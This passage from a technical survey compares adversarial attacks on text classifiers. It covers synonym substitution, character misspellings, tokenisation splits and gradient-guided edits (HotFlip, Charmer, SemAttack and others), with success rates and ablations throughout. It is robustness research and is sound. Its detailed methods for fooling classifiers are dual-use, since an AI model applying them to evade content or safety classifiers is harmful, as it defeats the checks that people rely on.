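BERT-Attack uses words almost as common as the originals and does about as well as TextFooler. BAE, which also takes its candidates from BERT, uses the rarest words on the news articles and succeeds least. Hauser and colleagues attribute BERT-Attack's success with common words to its loose constraints. It barely restricts how much a sentence may change, so it can use common words that alter the meaning, while attacks with stricter limits have to use words that the model doesn't know. This explanation fits their survey results for TextFooler, where participants judged that 24% of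 replacements preserved the meaning in context, compared with 7% for BERT-Attack. It doesn't explain BAE, whose replacements are rare but preserve the meaning least often, at 3%.

They also found that all four attacks tend to replace words that point to the correct label. On the news articles, 53% to 67% of the original words were relatively most frequent in texts with the correct label, but only 9% to 25% of the replacements were. On Yelp, the share fell from 73–76% to 34–45%. The substitutions would also fool a classifier that only counted words.

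A word unrelated to the labels would count as pointing to the right one about 25% of the time on AG News, which has four labels, and 50% on this Yelp task, which has two. TextFooler's replacements point to the right label at close to those rates (24.6% and 44.6%), so many of them may be neutral. PWWS's replacements lean more clearly towards wrong labels, pointing to the right one only 16.1% and 33.8% of the time.

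### Rare pairs of words

A word can be common by itself and still be unusual next to its neighbours. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted pairs and longer runs of words as well as single words. They ran six attacks, including Genetic, PWWS, TextFooler and SememePSO, on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. The average frequency of single words fell in 91.3% of the attacked texts, and that of pairs fell in 93.5%. In one example, "impressed" is replaced with "stunning", which is more common in the training data, but the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there.

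These percentages lack the control that makes the random-swap experiment informative. Lu and colleagues don't report how often an arbitrary synonym would lower the frequencies. Almost any swap breaks up a familiar phrase, so that rate could also be near 90%.

A second, more useful experiment used random substitutions in film reviews, with rarer words in some reviews and more common words in others. The models did worse on the reviews with rarer words. Because no attack chose the words, this is evidence that rarity does some harm. Rarity may not be the only difference between the two groups, however, because a rarer synonym may also be less exact.

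Lu and colleagues then trained models on texts altered to contain rarer pairs. This raised accuracy under attack on film reviews from 10.7% to 69.3%, averaged over three attacks and three kinds of model. Training on substitutions picked by the model's gradients raised it to 68.2%. So choosing training examples by rarity works about as well as choosing them by gradient, at least when both methods draw on the same synonyms.

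### How frequency shapes the vectors

If rare words do some harm, the victim's embeddings may explain why. Training adjusts a token's input vector mainly when the token appears in the text. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) summarises the argument that rare tokens therefore receive few updates and stay near their random starting points, so their vectors carry little information about their meaning. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) found that rare and common words occupy different regions of the embedding space, so a rare word can lie far from a common one with a similar meaning. An attack that replaces a common word with a rare synonym could therefore make a large change in the victim's embedding space while looking harmless to a reader.

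Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. Using a BERT classifier of film reviews, they replaced one token at a time with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in BERT's own embedding table, then measured how far the embedded text moved. They sorted tokens into ten bands by frequency and tested up to 50 sentences per band. Replacing rarer tokens moved the text further, and the smallest moves came mostly from punctuation and numbers.

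Conti and colleagues suggest that common tokens usually have a close neighbour of similar meaning, while rare ones don't. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had already reported the same geometry in BERT, where common words are packed densely and rare words are further from their neighbours.

The experiment replaces rare tokens, whereas attacks replace common words with rare ones. If the nearest neighbour of a rare token lies at distance D, every other token lies at least that far away, so replacing any other token with the rare one also moves the text by at least D. (This is only approximate here, because Conti and colleagues chose neighbours by angle and measured the move as a straight-line distance.) An attack that brings in a rare token should therefore move the text far in the victim's embedding space, even if the two words are close in the attack's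 own table.

A large move doesn't necessarily change the label, and Conti and colleagues did not record whether it did. The random WordNet swaps suggest that it often doesn't, because they introduced very rare words and RoBERTa still classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly.

#### How general the pattern is

Other models don't all have the same geometry. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's vector moved late in training. In two families of text-generating models, Pythia and SmolLM2, common tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In EuroBERT, which like BERT learns by filling in hidden words, the correlation was −0.2 for one size of model and 0.1 for another. The pattern is weakest, then, in the model most like those usually attacked. Bernas and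 colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's training method and its balanced mix of languages may be responsible.

*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that words cluster by frequency in both English and multilingual BERT, but rare words lie far from the origin in the English model and near it in the multilingual one.

The model's next step, normalisation, may also remove part of the difference. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the numbers within a rare token's vector vary more widely, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between frequency and variance. Normalisation then brings all the vectors to nearly the same length. Some information about frequency survives, so length can't be the only thing that carries it.

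Word frequency also affects the embedding space an attack uses. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and found that random pairs of words were more similar when both words were about equally common. An attack that looks up neighbours in plain GloVe should therefore tend to propose words about as common as the original, while one that uses WordNet should not have this tendency. If so, the source of candidate words would influence how rare an attack's replacements are before the victim model has any effect.

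### Explanations that remain untested

Rare replacements may fool the victim model for several reasons. The model may handle rare words badly because their vectors are poorly trained. The replacements may also lack the original words' association with the correct label. Or rarer synonyms may be less exact, so that the change in meaning fools the model and the rarity is incidental. The random-swap control shows that most of the rarity comes from the lists, but not which property makes one rare synonym fool RoBERTa when another doesn't.

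In a preliminary test, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues allowed the attacks to use only replacements as common as the original word. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left them with fewer candidates, which would weaken any attack. A fair test would compare this restriction with randomly shortening the candidate lists to the same length.

The two kinds of evidence also concern different text. The attack studies count words in the classifier's own training data, such as film reviews, whereas the geometry of BERT's or RoBERTa's vectors comes mostly from the much larger body of text the model first trained on. "Escudos", one of TextFooler's replacements for "story", is rare in film reviews but less so in news or history. These models also split many rare words into pieces, and each piece may be common. None of these studies measured whether the words that attacks introduce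 are rare in the sense that matters for the victim's vectors.

The existing attack logs could narrow this down. At each changed position, one could compare the chosen word with the candidates that the attack tried and rejected, looking at frequency, association with the label and distance in the victim model's embedding space. The chosen and rejected words come from the same list, so its bias towards rare words would cancel out.

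## Comparing character edits

Synonym lists and tables of word vectors don't include misspellings such as "chrming", so we can't look up its distance from "charming" or count the nearby alternatives. Two character attacks can still change the same word, but whether their edits are equivalent depends on the victim model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

### How one letter changes the tokens

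Many language models use a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words usually become single tokens, but their misspellings are too rare, so the tokeniser splits them into several tokens.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, print an example that uses the tokeniser of the Llama 3 models:

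| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| molecule | molecule |
| moleule | m, ole, ule |

Deleting one letter from "molecule" replaces its single token with three different ones. Instead of its vector for "molecule", the model receives three vectors that it also uses for parts of other words, and every later token moves two places along. Swapping a common word for a common synonym only replaces one vector with another. With less common words, a misspelling changes the input less, because the tokeniser splits them even when they are spelled correctly. "Choker", for example, is already split into "ch" and "oker".

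Older victim models that use whole words as tokens, by contrast, give every word outside a fixed dictionary the same "unknown" vector. Gao and colleagues designed DeepWordBug around this, and *TextBugger* gives the same explanation for its misspellings. The choice of letter hardly matters for these models. "Artsit", "Arxist" and "Artst" all become the same vector, so two attacks that misspell "Artist" differently have in effect made the same edit.

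This explanation mostly fails for BERT, which splits unfamiliar words into pieces. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports how many attacked texts contained BERT's unknown token. On five datasets, DeepWordBug never produced one, while TextBugger produced one in 17% to 50% of texts, probably because its look-alike characters can come from other alphabets.

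### How each attack picks the place and the character

DeepWordBug first ranks the words. Besides the masking score described earlier, Gao and colleagues propose two scores for models that process text from left to right. The head score is the change in the victim's output when a word is added to the text before it. The tail score is the change when the word is added to the text after it, and a combined score is a weighted sum of the two. DeepWordBug then misspells the top-ranked words in one of four ways, which turn "Computer" into "Comptuer" (swap), "Computnr" (substitute), "Compter" (delete) or "Comnputer" (insert). It picks the misspelling at random.

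TextBugger selects its edits more carefully, testing up to five candidates for each word and keeping the one that lowers the victim model's confidence most. For "foolish", the candidates are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and the embedding neighbour "silly". Deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters unchanged. TextBugger is meant to insert spaces only into words under six letters, although "foolish" has seven. When it can only query the victim, it ranks sentences by how confidently the victim labels each one alone, then ranks the words within them by how much deleting each one lowers that confidence.

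The attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) skips the ranking. It tries every permitted character edit in the text, keeps the best and repeats. It may not change a word's first or last letter, edit words of fewer than four letters, or edit the same word twice. It uses only lowercase English letters, and a replacement must be near the original letter on the keyboard.

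Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduce, also edits the whole text but shortens the search:

1. Place an empty slot before, between and after all the characters. "Hello" then has 11 places: five letters and six slots. Filling a slot inserts a character, and emptying a letter's place deletes it.
2. Put a space at each place in turn, or delete the space if there is one already. Record how far the victim moves towards a wrong label, and keep the 20 places with the largest effect.
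3. At those places, try a deletion and every character that occurs in the dataset. Keep the most harmful edit.
4. If the label hasn't changed, start again on the altered text, up to a limit of 10 edits (20 for news articles).

The film-review sentences average 214 places, and their dataset uses 55 different characters. Trying everything would take about 12,000 queries per edit, while the shortlist brings this down to about 1,300. (HotFlip avoids most of these queries by estimating each change from the victim's gradients.)

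### What choosing the place is worth

The table shows results for BERT. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Distance is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, so a swap of two letters counts as two. Replacing a whole word can add many more character edits, which inflates TextBugger's figures.

| Attack | Success, news | Success, QNLI | Success, film reviews | Distance, news | Distance, film reviews |
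|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 71.6% | 81.4% | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 75.8% | 68.5% | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.0% | 17.7% | 90.9% | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Charmer, one place | 95.9% | 94.7% | 100% | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Charmer, 20 places | 98.5% | 97.7% | 100% | 3.7 | 1.5 |

With a single character edit, Charmer changes the classifier's label for 64% of the film-review sentences. To test its shortlist of places to edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed one edit and varied the shortlist's length from 1 to 70 places. Success rose as the shortlist grew, but only slightly beyond 20 places. Random shortlists did much worse at every length, so the place matters even when the attack can try every character there.

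In another ablation, on the 2023 chat model Llama 2, the researchers masked each token to measure its importance, then let Charmer consider only places inside the ten most important tokens. Success on film reviews barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.5%, and the time per attack fell by more than half. On QNLI, success fell from 96.8% to 93.5%. Most of the useful places therefore lie inside tokens that an ordinary importance ranking would pick. This partly undercuts the paper's objection that earlier attacks can be suboptimal because they judge characters by the importance of their words.

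### Four things to compare

The type of edit an attack uses can depend on the system being attacked. On film reviews, TextBugger mostly inserted spaces when it attacked Microsoft's and Amazon's sentiment services, but mostly used look-alike characters against IBM's service and Facebook's fastText. It chose from the same five types of edit each time, so the difference must come from how the systems responded.

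The second is the position within the word, and the third is the character itself. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how much these matter by making Charmer follow the rules in Pruthi and colleagues' attack, apart from the keyboard rule, and then lifting one rule at a time. Against an ordinary BERT model, the full set of rules lowered the attack's success rate on film reviews only from 100% to 96.7%. The rules made a much larger difference against two defended models, one that corrects typos before the text reaches BERT and one that gives similar spellings a shared code.

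| Rule lifted | Success, typo corrector | Success, shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No change to the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| No change to the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| No change to short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| One edit per word | 74.1% | 5.5% |

The ability to insert a space or a dollar sign, or to change a first letter, matters a great deal when an attack targets a defended model. In one typical failure, the corrector turned "ch rming" into "cold running". Two character attacks can produce different edits solely because their rules differ, just as two word attacks can produce different substitutions because their candidate lists differ.

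The fourth is the resulting tokens, which can match even when the characters don't. BERT's tokeniser always separates punctuation from letters, so "for$ce" and "for%ce" share two of their three tokens, "for" and "ce". This may explain why Charmer's most common edits on all five datasets were insertions of punctuation and other special characters, since any such mark forces a token break wherever it is inserted. Similar edits can also produce different tokens. "Blak" and "beak" each drop one letter from "bleak", but "beak" is a real word, so the victim model's output may reflect a change of word rather than a misspelling.

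A researcher can compare two character edits by running the victim model's tokeniser on both altered words and calculating the Jaccard index of the two sets of tokens. The comparison should count edits that produce real words separately, and ignore capitalisation if the model does.

### The same words, but different letters

The published statistics on edits describe one attack at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the most common character changes for Charmer, and *TextBugger* reports the mix of edit types for its own attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also show what each attack did to the same 15 texts, so a small count can compare the attacks. The texts are the first three that BERT classified correctly in each of five datasets, so they were not hand-picked.

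DeepWordBug, Charmer and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues all succeeded on nine of the 15 texts. The table compares which words the attacks changed in eight of them. It leaves out the ninth, a news article much longer than the rest, in which DeepWordBug misspelled about 16 words and Charmer changed only two. The table also includes TextFooler, which replaces whole words. Where Charmer joined "a campaign" into "a2campaign", the count treats "campaign" as the changed word. The chance baseline assumes that the attacks could have changed any word.

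| Pair | Texts with a shared word | Mean position agreement | Chance | Identical edits at shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug and Pruthi and colleagues | 7 of 8 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepWordBug and Charmer | 6 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1 of 6 |
| Pruthi and colleagues and Charmer | 5 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 of 5 |
| TextFooler and Charmer | 5 of 8 | 0.42 | 0.11 | none possible |

The attacks chose the same words far more often than chance predicts. Even if only half of the words had been worth changing, the chance baselines would be below 0.3. However, the three character attacks edited the letters within those words differently. In a sentence ending "came into force", they changed "force" to "ofrce", "forde" and "for$ce". In "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", they changed "bleak" to "blak", "beak" and "ableak". Position agreement between the three was lower in the news article,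 at roughly 0.06 to 0.3, but all of them changed "Study", to "SWtudy", "Stumy" and "StuJdy".

One of the two identical edits was "sarched" for "searched". This may be luck, because DeepWordBug picks its misspelling at random. If its four types of misspelling are equally likely, it would match at least one of the other attack's edits at the nine shared words nearly one time in five. The other identical edit was "yikes" for "likes", though Charmer capitalized the Y. The probability of that match by chance is one in 500 or less, but two matches are too few to support a conclusion. Outside the eight texts, Charmer also changed "biggest" to "biggeAt", and Pruthi and colleagues' attack changed it to "biggeat". These are the same word to a model that ignores capitals.

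Eight short texts are too few to give a reliable rate for any pair, but the pattern resembles the "dullest" example in the previous section, where three attacks replaced the same word with three different ones.

#### A shared word is not a shared weakness

A training experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggests that TextFooler and Charmer exploit different flaws, even though they often changed the same word. The researchers trained BERT on film reviews in three ways: normally, with examples from Charmer, and with examples from TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces tokens. They then attacked each model with TextFooler and with a version of Charmer limited to one edit.

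| Training | Accuracy before attack | Charmer's success | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With Charmer | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With TextGrad | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against misspellings cut Charmer's success by more than two thirds but had no effect on TextFooler's. Training against token replacements helped against TextFooler but not against Charmer. Both attacks may identify the same word as the one the label depends on, but the model's robustness to misspellings of that word seems largely separate from its robustness to substitutes for it.

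### Breaking a word without misspelling it

A misspelling changes both a word's letters and how the word is split into tokens, so when the attack succeeds, it is unclear which change caused the error. Steger and colleagues' experiments separate the two by changing the split without changing the spelling. A vocabulary that contains "revolution" as one token also contains smaller pieces, so a program can feed the model "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead.

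A Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters was fine-tuned to answer questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends with "o". It answered 94.0% correctly when the text was split into tokens in the usual way. Random splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8 percentage points. An attack that searched step by step for the most harmful splits lowered it to 6.1% without changing any characters.

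Fine-tuning on varied splits of the same questions removed most of this weakness. One version sampled evenly from all splits with a given number of breaks. When it added an average of one break per token, accuracy was 94.8% with the usual splits and slightly higher with random ones. Under attack, a model trained with this version still answered 69.6% of questions correctly. Sampling evenly matters most when there are few breaks. With one added break per ten tokens, random splits lowered accuracy by 4.8 points after this training and by 11.7 points after training with StochasTok, an earlier method that favours some splits and can't produce others.

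Questions about spelling probably exaggerate the effect, since they depend on exactly what a split changes. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, given ten worked examples and no extra training, lost 13.6 points on the spelling questions when the splits were random. It lost between 2 and 7 points on six ordinary benchmarks of science and common sense. Random splits therefore do some harm, but much less than splits that an attack has chosen.

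#### Distance between versions of the same word

To see what the training changed inside the model, Steger and colleagues took common English words and drew 50 random splits of each. They recorded the word's internal vector under each split at every layer, scaled it to length 1, and measured its distance from the vector for the usual split. Fine-tuning on varied splits brought the versions of a word closer together than in the original model, most clearly in the deeper layers, but fine-tuning on the usual splits did not.

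A character edit first changes the input vectors, but later layers of the model can undo part of that change. Comparing only how far edits move the input vectors will overstate their effect on a model that undoes much of the change. Measuring the distance in a deeper layer as well would show how much of the change remains.

Steger and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the model's output can change. This limit grows with the square root of the number of changed tokens. They assume in the proof that each change replaces one token with another in the same position. But a split adds tokens and shifts all the later ones, so the limit doesn't strictly cover the case they tested, and the measured distances are better evidence.

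It is less clear whether this training protects against real misspellings, because "moleule" is missing the "c" that every split of "molecule" keeps. The closest evidence comes from a very small model (50 million parameters), which the researchers trained from scratch with and without varied splits. On questions containing keyboard typos, accuracy was 29.3% without varied splits and 41.5% with them. Those percentages match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may be only five questions. With varied splits, accuracy over the whole test fell slightly.

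Running Charmer on the billion-parameter model before and after the training would be a more direct test. If its edits work mainly by breaking tokens, they should succeed much less often after the training. If they still succeed, the letters themselves must matter, and two attacks that break tokens in the same way using different letters shouldn't count as having made the same edit.

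## Comparing attacks that follow the model's gradients

Most of the attacks compared so far take their replacements from an outside list and use the victim model only to choose among them. Gradient attacks also use the victim's embedding space to find replacements. Two gradient attacks on the same victim model and text will often choose different words, even though they start from the same vectors and can use the same gradient. This is because the gradient gives only a direction, and attacks have different rules for turning a direction into a word.

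### HotFlip's estimate

Suppose a text contains the word w, with vector e_w, and an attack considers replacing it with v, whose vector is e_v. Write J for the victim model's loss, a measure of its error on the correct label, and g for the gradient of J with respect to the vector at that position. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. If the rate stayed the same all the way from e_w to e_v, the loss would rise by the dot product of the move and the gradient:

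ΔJ ≈ (e_v − e_w) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues write HotFlip's estimate in another form, using a one-hot vector x that has a 1 in the token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing w with v lowers w's entry from 1 to 0 and raises v's from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise is ∂J/∂x_v − ∂J/∂x_w. The token's embedding is the sum of the embedding table's rows, each multiplied by its entry in x. By the chain rule, ∂J/∂x_v is e_v · g, so the two forms are equal.

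Gradient-based attacks are faster than testing every replacement directly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position, and scoring the replacements then takes only dot products. Direct testing of a 20-token text would take about 610,000 forward passes with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens.

The estimate can also be written as a product, where θ is the angle between the move and the gradient:

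(e_v − e_w) · g = ‖e_v − e_w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

A replacement therefore scores higher if it lies further away at the same angle. HotFlip also uses the formula to choose the position and the replacement together. Suppose the gradient has length 1 at one position, where the best candidate lies 0.5 away in the gradient's direction. At another position the gradient has length 0.4, but a candidate lies 3 away in its direction. The estimates are 0.5 and 1.2, so HotFlip changes the second position. The gradient ranking that Yoo and colleagues tested compares only gradient lengths, so it would start with the first.

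Once the position is fixed, e_w · g is the same for every candidate, and the order depends only on e_v · g. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on language models that look up documents, uses this to score its candidates. Attacks that share the formula can still rank tokens differently if they take the gradient of a different loss or at a different point:

- *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) looks for a short phrase that works on many texts, so it averages the gradient over a batch of them.
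- *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the loss of a second model that learns from the text, and picks the position and token that should harm its learning most.
- *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) first replaces the word with a mask and takes the gradient there, so it estimates the change from the mask to the new word.

### A short step can lead to another word

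Another kind of attack moves the word's vector a short way along the gradient and then snaps it to the nearest word, which becomes the replacement. An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can differ from HotFlip. The original word lies at (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0.5), and there are three candidate replacements. A step of length 0.6 along the gradient ends at about (0.54, 0.27).

| Candidate | Vector | HotFlip's estimate | Distance from the original word | Distance from the end of the step |
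|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.64 |
| C | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

HotFlip picks B, which has by far the highest estimate, while the short step snaps to A. Although the two attacks use the same model, gradient and candidates, they choose different replacements for the same position, which gives a position agreement of 1 and a replacement agreement of 0.

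The length of the step decides the result. A step shorter than about 0.28 snaps back to the original word, so the attack makes no edit. Between 0.28 and 1.33 it snaps to A, and beyond 1.33 it snaps to B, as HotFlip does. To see why, write d for the move from the original word to a candidate, u for the gradient scaled to length 1, and t for the length of the step. The nearest word to the end of the step is the one with the largest value of

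d · u − ‖d‖² / (2t)

The first term ranks the candidates in the same order as HotFlip, and the second penalises distance. The penalty shrinks as the step grows, so a snapping attack with a very long step chooses the same word as HotFlip. The choices of two snapping attacks with different step lengths can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from HotFlip's.

#### When the estimate is wrong

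HotFlip's estimate fails when the slope of the loss changes between the two words, which is more likely when they are far apart. Suppose the loss in the example rises by d · g − ½‖d‖², so that it climbs more and more slowly and then falls. The rise is then 0.375 for A, 0.30 for C and 0 for B, so HotFlip's choice, B, doesn't raise the loss at all, and the short step's choice, A, raises it most. If the loss curves half as much, B is the best choice, with a rise of 1.25. Neither rule is always right, and the gradient at the original word isn't enough to tell which case applies.

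The estimate can also be wrong when an attack makes several edits, because each edit changes the gradient at the other positions. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after every change, and its beam search ranks a sequence of edits by adding up their estimates. When Ebrahimi and colleagues needed examples quickly for training, they made all the highest-scoring changes after a single backward pass. The same formula can therefore produce different edits depending on how often the attack updates the gradient.

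### What snapping can produce

Defences that train on gradient steps usually feed the moved vectors straight to the model, without snapping them to the nearest tokens. *SemRoDe* gives an example from one such defence, FreeLB++, in which the vectors move far enough to change their nearest tokens. After about 30 steps with a step size of 5, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" in a news text becomes "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors", and "could be" later in the text becomes "xiao ko".

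FreeLB++ replaced "already" with "strong" and "on" with "love", which are poor substitutes. A possible reason is that the snapping formula barely penalizes distance when the total move is long. On the same text, TextFooler replaced "majors" with "commandant" and "Line" with "Routing", which are also poor synonyms but at least keep nouns as nouns. The two methods changed none of the same words. FreeLB++ mostly changed function words, which TextFooler is not allowed to change, so a comparison of the positions they changed would have to exclude those words.

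This is a single example, deliberately run with many steps. *SemRoDe* reports that training with so many steps made the defence worse. Its normal, shorter steps may never reach another token, leaving no substitution to compare.

Moving a token's vector without reaching another token also seems to exploit different weaknesses than replacing the token does. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level news classifier in several ways and attacked each version with HotFlip, which succeeded 98.2% of the time against the ordinary version. Training on moved character vectors lowered this to 87.4%, while training on HotFlip's actual character changes lowered it to 69.3%. Part of that difference is expected, because the latter version was trained on the same attack used to test it.

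Attacks can avoid unrelated words by filtering the candidates before using the gradient. In their word-level test, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a different dictionary form, as well as meeting the similarity limit of 0.8. They could then fool the classifier with one or two changes on only 41 film reviews, about 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In one negative review, "nice" became "wonderful". With such a filter, a word's few close neighbours may determine the replacement more than the gradient does.

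### Changing only a few positions

HotFlip changes one token at a time, but a gradient step moves the vectors at every position. An attack that uses such steps therefore needs a rule that keeps most of the text unchanged. Perturbation sparsity, meaning how few positions the attack changes, depends on that rule.

#### A quota

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, compute a gradient step for every word in a film review and keep only a fixed share of the steps, the longest quarter in their main experiment. For each remaining word, they find which of its 15 nearest neighbours in the classifier's own embedding space lies in the direction closest to that of the step, and keep only the part of the step that points towards that neighbour.

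The length of each move depends on the length of the gradient at that position, so with a single step this rule ranks positions just as Yoo and colleagues' gradient ranking does. (This assumes that the step is scaled over the whole review, as the paper's main formula has it. The printed algorithm scales each word's move separately, which would make all the moves equally long and leave nothing to rank.)

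This rule selects a neighbour by angle, regardless of distance. In the two-dimensional example, B lies exactly in the gradient's direction, so the rule selects B. But a step of length 0.6 towards B ends nearest to A. In Barham and Feizi's experiments, the moved vectors mostly stayed closer to the original word than to any other. The same move can therefore count as one substitution, a different one or none, depending on whether one records the word in that direction, the nearest candidate or the nearest word including the original.

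| What the method moves | Perplexity of the reviews | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 117.93 | 92.69% |
| Every word, in any direction | 122.53 | 93.58% |
| Every word, by a mixture of directions to neighbours | 123.86 | 93.58% |
| A quarter of the words, each towards one neighbour | 119.02 | 93.54% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a smaller rise means the altered reviews look more like real ones. The sparse rule raises it by 1.09, compared with 4.60 when every word moves freely. Most of this improvement could come from the quota alone. If each moved word added equally to the perplexity, moving only a quarter of them would cut the rise from 4.60 to 1.15. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the quota from the effect of the choice of neighbour. The quota also still allows many moves, about 60 per review, since the reviews average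 about 240 words.

#### A price for every move

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, set no quota and instead charge the attack for moving words. Write r_i for the move at position i and J for the victim's loss. Their attack looks for the moves that minimise

−J + α (‖r_1‖ + ‖r_2‖ + … + ‖r_n‖)

where α sets the price. The sum adds up lengths, not squared lengths, and this is what keeps some words in place. Moving word i a short distance s in its best direction raises the loss by about ‖g_i‖s and costs αs, so it pays only where the gradient is longer than α. With squared lengths, a tiny move would cost almost nothing, and every word would move a little.

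The penalty therefore works as a threshold on the length of the gradient, at least for the first small moves. A quota and a threshold that use the same gradients would both take positions from the top of the same ranking, but in different numbers. If the quota keeps 60 words and the threshold keeps six, all six are among the 60, but the Jaccard index is 0.1.

After each step, the attack snaps every vector to the token with the most similar direction in GPT-2's embedding space. (The printed formula selects the smallest cosine similarity, but the text makes clear that the largest is meant.) If this produces a text that the attack has already tried, it continues from the unsnapped vectors. Short moves can then add up until they reach a new token, whereas an attack that always snapped might keep returning to the original word. The attack starts with a high penalty and lowers it only if the attack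 fails.

The attack reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 models fine-tuned as classifiers from 94.8% to 0.4% on news articles, from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews, and from 81.7% to 3.0% or less on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues increased the penalty in the news article tests, the attack changed fewer tokens and kept the texts more similar to the originals, but succeeded less often.

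The three printed examples suggest that words of the same kind can be close in the victim's embedding space even if they aren't synonyms. The attack replaced "Linux" with "PC", "Most" with "Many", and "0" with "1" in a rating of a restaurant's food. The second edit may not be a failure of the model. In that example, the first sentence says that an amphitheatre stages rock concerts. The model changed its answer to "follows" when "Most rock concerts take place" there became "Many rock concerts take place" there, and the edited sentence does come much closer to following from the first.

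#### A restricted list

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also searches for a small move that changes the label, but maps each vector only to words on a candidate list. The paper tests three sources for this list, which are misspellings, WordNet synonyms and neighbours in BERT's embedding space. The BERT source takes account of context. It holds vectors for each word from up to 100 Wikipedia sentences, and a candidate must appear more than eight times among the 700 vectors nearest to the original word's vector in its sentence.

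Wang and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers of Yelp reviews and of SNLI sentence pairs, and ran HotFlip on the same classifiers.

| Attack and source | Average list length | Success, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp | Success, SNLI | Words changed, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack, misspellings | 5.0 | 42.4% | 4.7% | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 2.4 | 84.6% | 6.7% | 53.8% | 14.8% |
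| SemAttack, BERT neighbours | 4.5 | 91.3% | 4.7% | 90.2% | 15.3% |
| SemAttack, all three | 11.9 | 97.6% | 4.3% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| HotFlip | whole vocabulary | 71.5% | 14.9% | 83.3% | 27.0% |

The first four rows use the same victim models and the same search, so the differences between them come from the candidate lists. The kind of candidate matters more than the number, since WordNet's lists are half as long as the misspelling lists, but attacks using WordNet succeed about twice as often or more. On Yelp, combining the sources also lowers the number of changed words, probably because a stronger replacement at one position makes a second edit unnecessary.

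Although HotFlip can choose from the whole vocabulary, it changes far more words than SemAttack and succeeds less often than SemAttack's combined version. This could be because HotFlip's estimate often misjudges distant words. But SemAttack also refines its moves over as many as 100 steps, which may explain some or all of the difference.

Attacks that draw replacements from different lists may be unable to choose the same one. In a review that calls a hotel "good", the misspellings include "gopd" and "god", WordNet's list includes "estimable" and "dependable", and BERT's neighbours include "spacious" and "wonderful". The three lists have no words in common except "good" itself. Versions of SemAttack that use different sources therefore could not choose the same replacement for this word, even if they followed the same gradient.

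Wang and colleagues also tested how the measure of a move's size affects sparsity, using Chinese news headlines and the whole vocabulary as the list. They normally measure the ordinary length of all the moves combined. Adding up the absolute values of all the numbers in the moves instead favours moves in which most of those numbers are zero. In attacks that aimed for one particular wrong label, with the other settings unchanged, this reduced the average number of changed characters from 3.0 to 2.0 but lowered the success rate from 94.5% to 79.7%. Two versions of one attack can therefore change quite different sets of positions only because they measure size differently.

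### Gradient-chosen and random tokens in the same place

Changing any token does some harm, so none of these results shows how much of the harm comes from the gradient's choice of token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. The study used 300 Wikipedia passages and six text-generating models (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5).

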